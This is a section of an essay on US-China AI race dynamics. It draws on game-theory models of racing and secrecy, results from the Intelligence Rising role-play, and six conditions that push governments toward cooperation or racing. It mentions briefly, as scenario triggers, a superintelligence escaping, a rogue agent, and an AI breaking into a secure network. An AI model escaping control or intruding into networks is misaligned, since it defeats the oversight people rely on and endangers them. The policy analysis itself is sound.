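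The threat also fails if everyone knows when the last round will be. Nobody can punish cheating in that round afterward, so in a prisoner's dilemma both countries accelerate. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A treaty with a fixed expiry date could have a milder version of this problem.

The game assumes that the two countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the dangers. It also assumes that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer added more danger than *g*, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Someone who thinks each additional project greatly raises the risk of extinction therefore has an argument for restraint that the game leaves out.

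### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

Countries in the RAND game know everything except each other's choice. Real governments also have to guess how capable their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals' capabilities could lead competitors to take more risks rather than fewer.

In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and because precautions slow it down, its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. A scale called enmity measures how much teams mind a rival winning. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

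Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Skill matters more (*μ* = 2), enmity 1 | Cutting corners matters more (*μ* = 0.5), enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader with a close rival also takes big risks. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

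The exception is the second column, where enmity is milder, the reward for cutting corners is large, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that depends on the lead:

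chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how strongly a lead determines who wins the race. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins about 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Cutting corners to stay ahead of a close rival achieves little when luck plays a large part, but both sides cut corners when a tiny lead settles the race.

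Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. But hiding capabilities also caused trouble. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force came to believe it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them as illustrations.

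A small lead could matter more later in an AI race. While people do most of the research, a company two months behind can catch up through luck or a good idea. Once AI does the research, a small lead may grow too quickly for rivals to catch up, as it does in *AI 2027*. If so, publishing capabilities would become more dangerous as the race goes on.

### Capability and compliance

Neither model of information includes a treaty. In both, "public information" means that each side knows how strong the other is. But to keep an agreement, a country needs to know whether its rival has stayed within the rules. The RAND game represents this as *r*, and a higher *r* always makes restraint more attractive.

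A check can sometimes show whether a developer is following a rule without revealing how capable its models are, or the reverse. The training test described in the previous section would produce only a "pass" or "fail", so inspectors could confirm that a run stayed under its limit without learning how good the model was. A developer that published its models' test scores would give competitors some evidence of its capabilities, but they could not tell from the scores whether it was following any particular safety rule.

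In practice, information about capability and information about compliance overlap. Anyone who can count a rival's chips can estimate what it could train, and AI 2040's total research transparency would reveal both. Plan A also lets other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. If the agreement collapsed, several bitter rivals would know that they were nearly level, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model when skill matters most. Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres to prevent a race after such a collapse.

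### What players did in Intelligence Rising

People under pressure may not behave as the models assume. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed a role-play game, Intelligence Rising, to explore such decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

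Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and decides what AI research to do. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final roll usually determines whether it is safe. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

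Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI together in only a "few" games, but give no exact count. After such an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little work into verification, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, spent several game years building trust and then signed agreements with strict verification. Governments generally had to get their own companies to cooperate first, by nationalising them or forming a partnership with them. Negotiations usually failed if they began near the end of the game, when it was already becoming clear who would win.

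Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to see a promise of autonomy as critical. Each government needed to believe that it would survive, with its own political system, if the other side got advanced AI first. Without that assurance, the runner-up could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence, and in "quite a few" games it attacked.

Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, and facilitators in almost all the games explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting. No deploying team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, so having a team that championed safety was not enough.

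The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. The rules may also have encouraged cheating, because the facilitator's secret question reminded players that they could cheat, and in the final turn they had no future cooperation to lose. The threat in the repeated RAND game fails at the same point. The refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because so many players were already worried about AI safety.

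### Six conditions

The models, role-plays and scenarios point to six conditions that could move a government or company towards one route or the other.

| Condition | Favours cooperation when | Favours racing or secrecy when | Scenarios that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in accident risk | Both sides think racing could ruin them | Only one side does | MIRI's joint halt, Plan A |
| Size of the lead | The leader will share and the laggard expects to lose | The leader expects to win, or a hostile laggard is close | Plan A, the race ending of *AI 2027* |
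| Ability to check | Inspectors find cheating quickly | Cheating could stay hidden until AGI arrives | MIRI's joint halt, Plan A |
| A visible incident | It reveals a danger that both sides share | It mainly reveals a rival's strength | The Corked Bottle, Diplomacy |
| Domestic politics | Voters and officials fear what a winner could do at home | A new government abandons the deal | Plan A |
| Cheaper algorithms | Inspectors can still find every dangerous project | Small hidden projects become dangerous | Plan A, MIRI's joint halt |

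### Belief in accident risk

A country that becomes more afraid of accidents puts a higher value on *c*, but this may change nothing if its rival doesn't do the same. In the earlier example, suppose Washington puts *c* at 20 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does. If Washington understands this, it will accelerate too, despite its greater fear, because it gets 40 by accelerating and 24 by holding back. For fear of accidents to lead to restraint, both governments have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does.

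The joint halt that Scher and colleagues propose depends most heavily on fear, because it could last for decades and offers the winner of a race nothing in return. Scott Alexander's version of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten requires less fear, since China would have a selfish reason to sign even if its leaders were only moderately worried. Fear has less effect in RAND's scenario The Corked Bottle, where an accident frightens both countries into signing a treaty but not into obeying it.

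A common danger can lead enemies to cooperate without making them trust each other. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly against Germany while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project. The comparison offers some hope that rivals can cooperate, but it also shows how easily a government can take the cooperative and covert routes at once.

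### The size of the lead

The models differ on whether a large gap is good. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, a wide gap reduces risk because the laggard sees little point in racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind may gamble on it.

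Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful nuclear energy. They find that when the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. This is plausibly because a laggard close behind would give up too much by signing, while a leader far ahead has little need to share discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

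MacAskill's proposal for an American-led AGI project has the same structure, since it offers a share of the benefits to countries that respect its limit on training. That offer would probably appeal more to a middle-sized country with no chance of winning than to China.

What a deal does to the lead matters as much as how large the lead is. Return to the illustration and suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of being first whenever both countries develop AI at the same pace:

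| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 84 − *c* | 36 − *c* |
| Both slow down and the American lead remains | 84 | 36 |
| Both slow down and the agreement enforces a tie | 60 | 60 |

Both countries prefer either slowdown to a race in which they bear the cost *c*. But the United States would accept a tie over a race only if *c* were greater than 24, while China would gain at least 24 from a tie. An agreement that preserves the American lead is easier for the United States to accept, but China would have more reason to cheat on it.

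This helps explain why Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie, while the American president in the race ending of *AI 2027* refuses even a pause.

### The ability to check

Better checks make a country more confident that its rival is complying and shorten the time in which a cheater can benefit. Plan A and MIRI's proposal both depend on these effects, and both would develop monitoring before placing strict limits on AI.

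In the Arms race scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the United States rejects a pause that it cannot verify. In one ending, however, it accepts a truce after a nuclear standoff, before any auditors arrive. The RAND game can explain both decisions. With *g* at 16 and a cost of 20, the United States would need more than 80 per cent confidence in the other side. If a standoff raised the perceived cost to 160, it would need just over 10 per cent. Fear can therefore lead a state to accept an agreement that it cannot verify well, at least until the crisis passes.

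Better technology may not be enough if, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, neither government wants to appear to give in. Inspections can also encourage secrecy, because a government that expects inspectors to learn its military capabilities or steal its methods has a reason to hide that work. Narrow tests would give it less reason to do so than broad access would.

### A visible incident

Unlike private warnings from experts, an accident gives both governments the same evidence at the same time. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents caused by rushing could also provoke public anger, which could stall the country that rushed and reduce the advantage it expected. In their notation, *x* would rise and *g* would fall, making restraint more attractive even to leaders who cared little about catastrophe.

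Scenarios differ on how serious the incident has to be. In the Diplomacy scenario, one rogue agent is enough to start cooperation on safety. In Plan A, several alarming episodes convince the American government that events are out of control. In the AI Futures Project's role-play exercises, agreements to shut down AI development usually came only after a superintelligence had escaped. In reality, the Hugging Face break-in did not lead to limits on development.

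An incident can also push actors the other way, because an AI that escapes or breaks into a secure network has shown how capable it is. A rival government might react as Americans did to Sputnik and decide it has to catch up. This seems more likely if the developer tries to hide what happened, since outsiders would then see the capability without evidence that the developer had lost control of the AI.

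Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. He says the AI Futures Project released Plan A with this in mind. If this view is right, work on inspection equipment and treaty drafts before an accident could determine which route governments take after it.

### Domestic politics

Superintelligence could threaten a country's own citizens in a way that nuclear weapons do not. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't plausibly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, while AI could be extremely effective in an internal power struggle. Legislators and voters therefore have a reason to want outside checks, even on a project run by their own side. The leaders who would gain that power are usually the ones who negotiate, and they may not want such checks.

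Elections make long agreements harder. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators hold an American election every four game years, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. This reflects the players as much as the parties, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players were poor at switching from one party to the other. Outside the game, a Republican president's government opened the AI dialogue with China in 2026. More generally, a rival has less confidence in a deal today because it can't be sure the next government will keep it.

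Analysts also make opposite assumptions about types of government. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy therefore takes more risks than it would against another democracy. Players in Intelligence Rising usually portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and as more consistent. Neither is good evidence about real Chinese leaders, because the first is an assumption in a model and the second reflects how players, most of them Western, imagined those leaders.

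Governments may need control over their own companies before they can promise anything to a rival. Players in Intelligence Rising found companies easier to control in China, while American companies more often worked secretly against their government's commitments. But the same control also makes a secret national project possible. Kokotajlo prefers to regulate American companies first, which would give the government some of that control without having the state take over the research.

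### Cheaper algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs, which makes the project easier to hide. They also increase the number of teams that could race, so an agreement between the United States and China might leave out the country or company that matters most. In the Armstrong model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent when everyone's capability is known, *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

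MIRI's draft would restrict the research. Plan A would publish most of it and rely mainly on more chips for progress, while Davidson would rather stop building chips. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether governments find it easier to control research or chip factories, and on what a covert project could do with each.

More efficient methods could help cooperation by making safe, useful AI cheap to build, because countries would then lose less by giving up the most powerful systems. That benefit would last only until the same methods made dangerous AI just as cheap.

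### What sends a cooperating party back into secrecy

Atomic research is an early example of scientists moving from openness to secrecy. Openness was easy while nobody knew whether the research would lead to a weapon. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb in 1939–40 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. American scientists started concealing their work as a bomb began to look achievable. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly well how much longer a bomb would take, and spending rose sharply.

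An AI agreement could face the same pressure. A company that found a way to make training far cheaper would have much more to gain from hiding it than from reporting it. The repeated RAND game shows why a government might also see more to gain from hiding near the end, when AGI could arrive before the rival had time to respond. A ceiling on capabilities would help by keeping everyone further from that point. But Plan A pauses with expert-level AI and enormous numbers of chips, so someone who cheated in the late 2030s might need only days to reach superintelligence.

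A government might also return to secrecy because it expects others to. It could hide some chips as insurance, and a rival that discovered them could not easily tell whether they were insurance or part of an attempt to win.

Success can weaken an agreement too. In some games of Intelligence Rising, governments took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals. If an agreement prevents accidents for ten years, leaders who have never seen an accident may conclude that the danger was small. In the RAND game, their estimate of *c* would fall while the prize for winning stayed the same.
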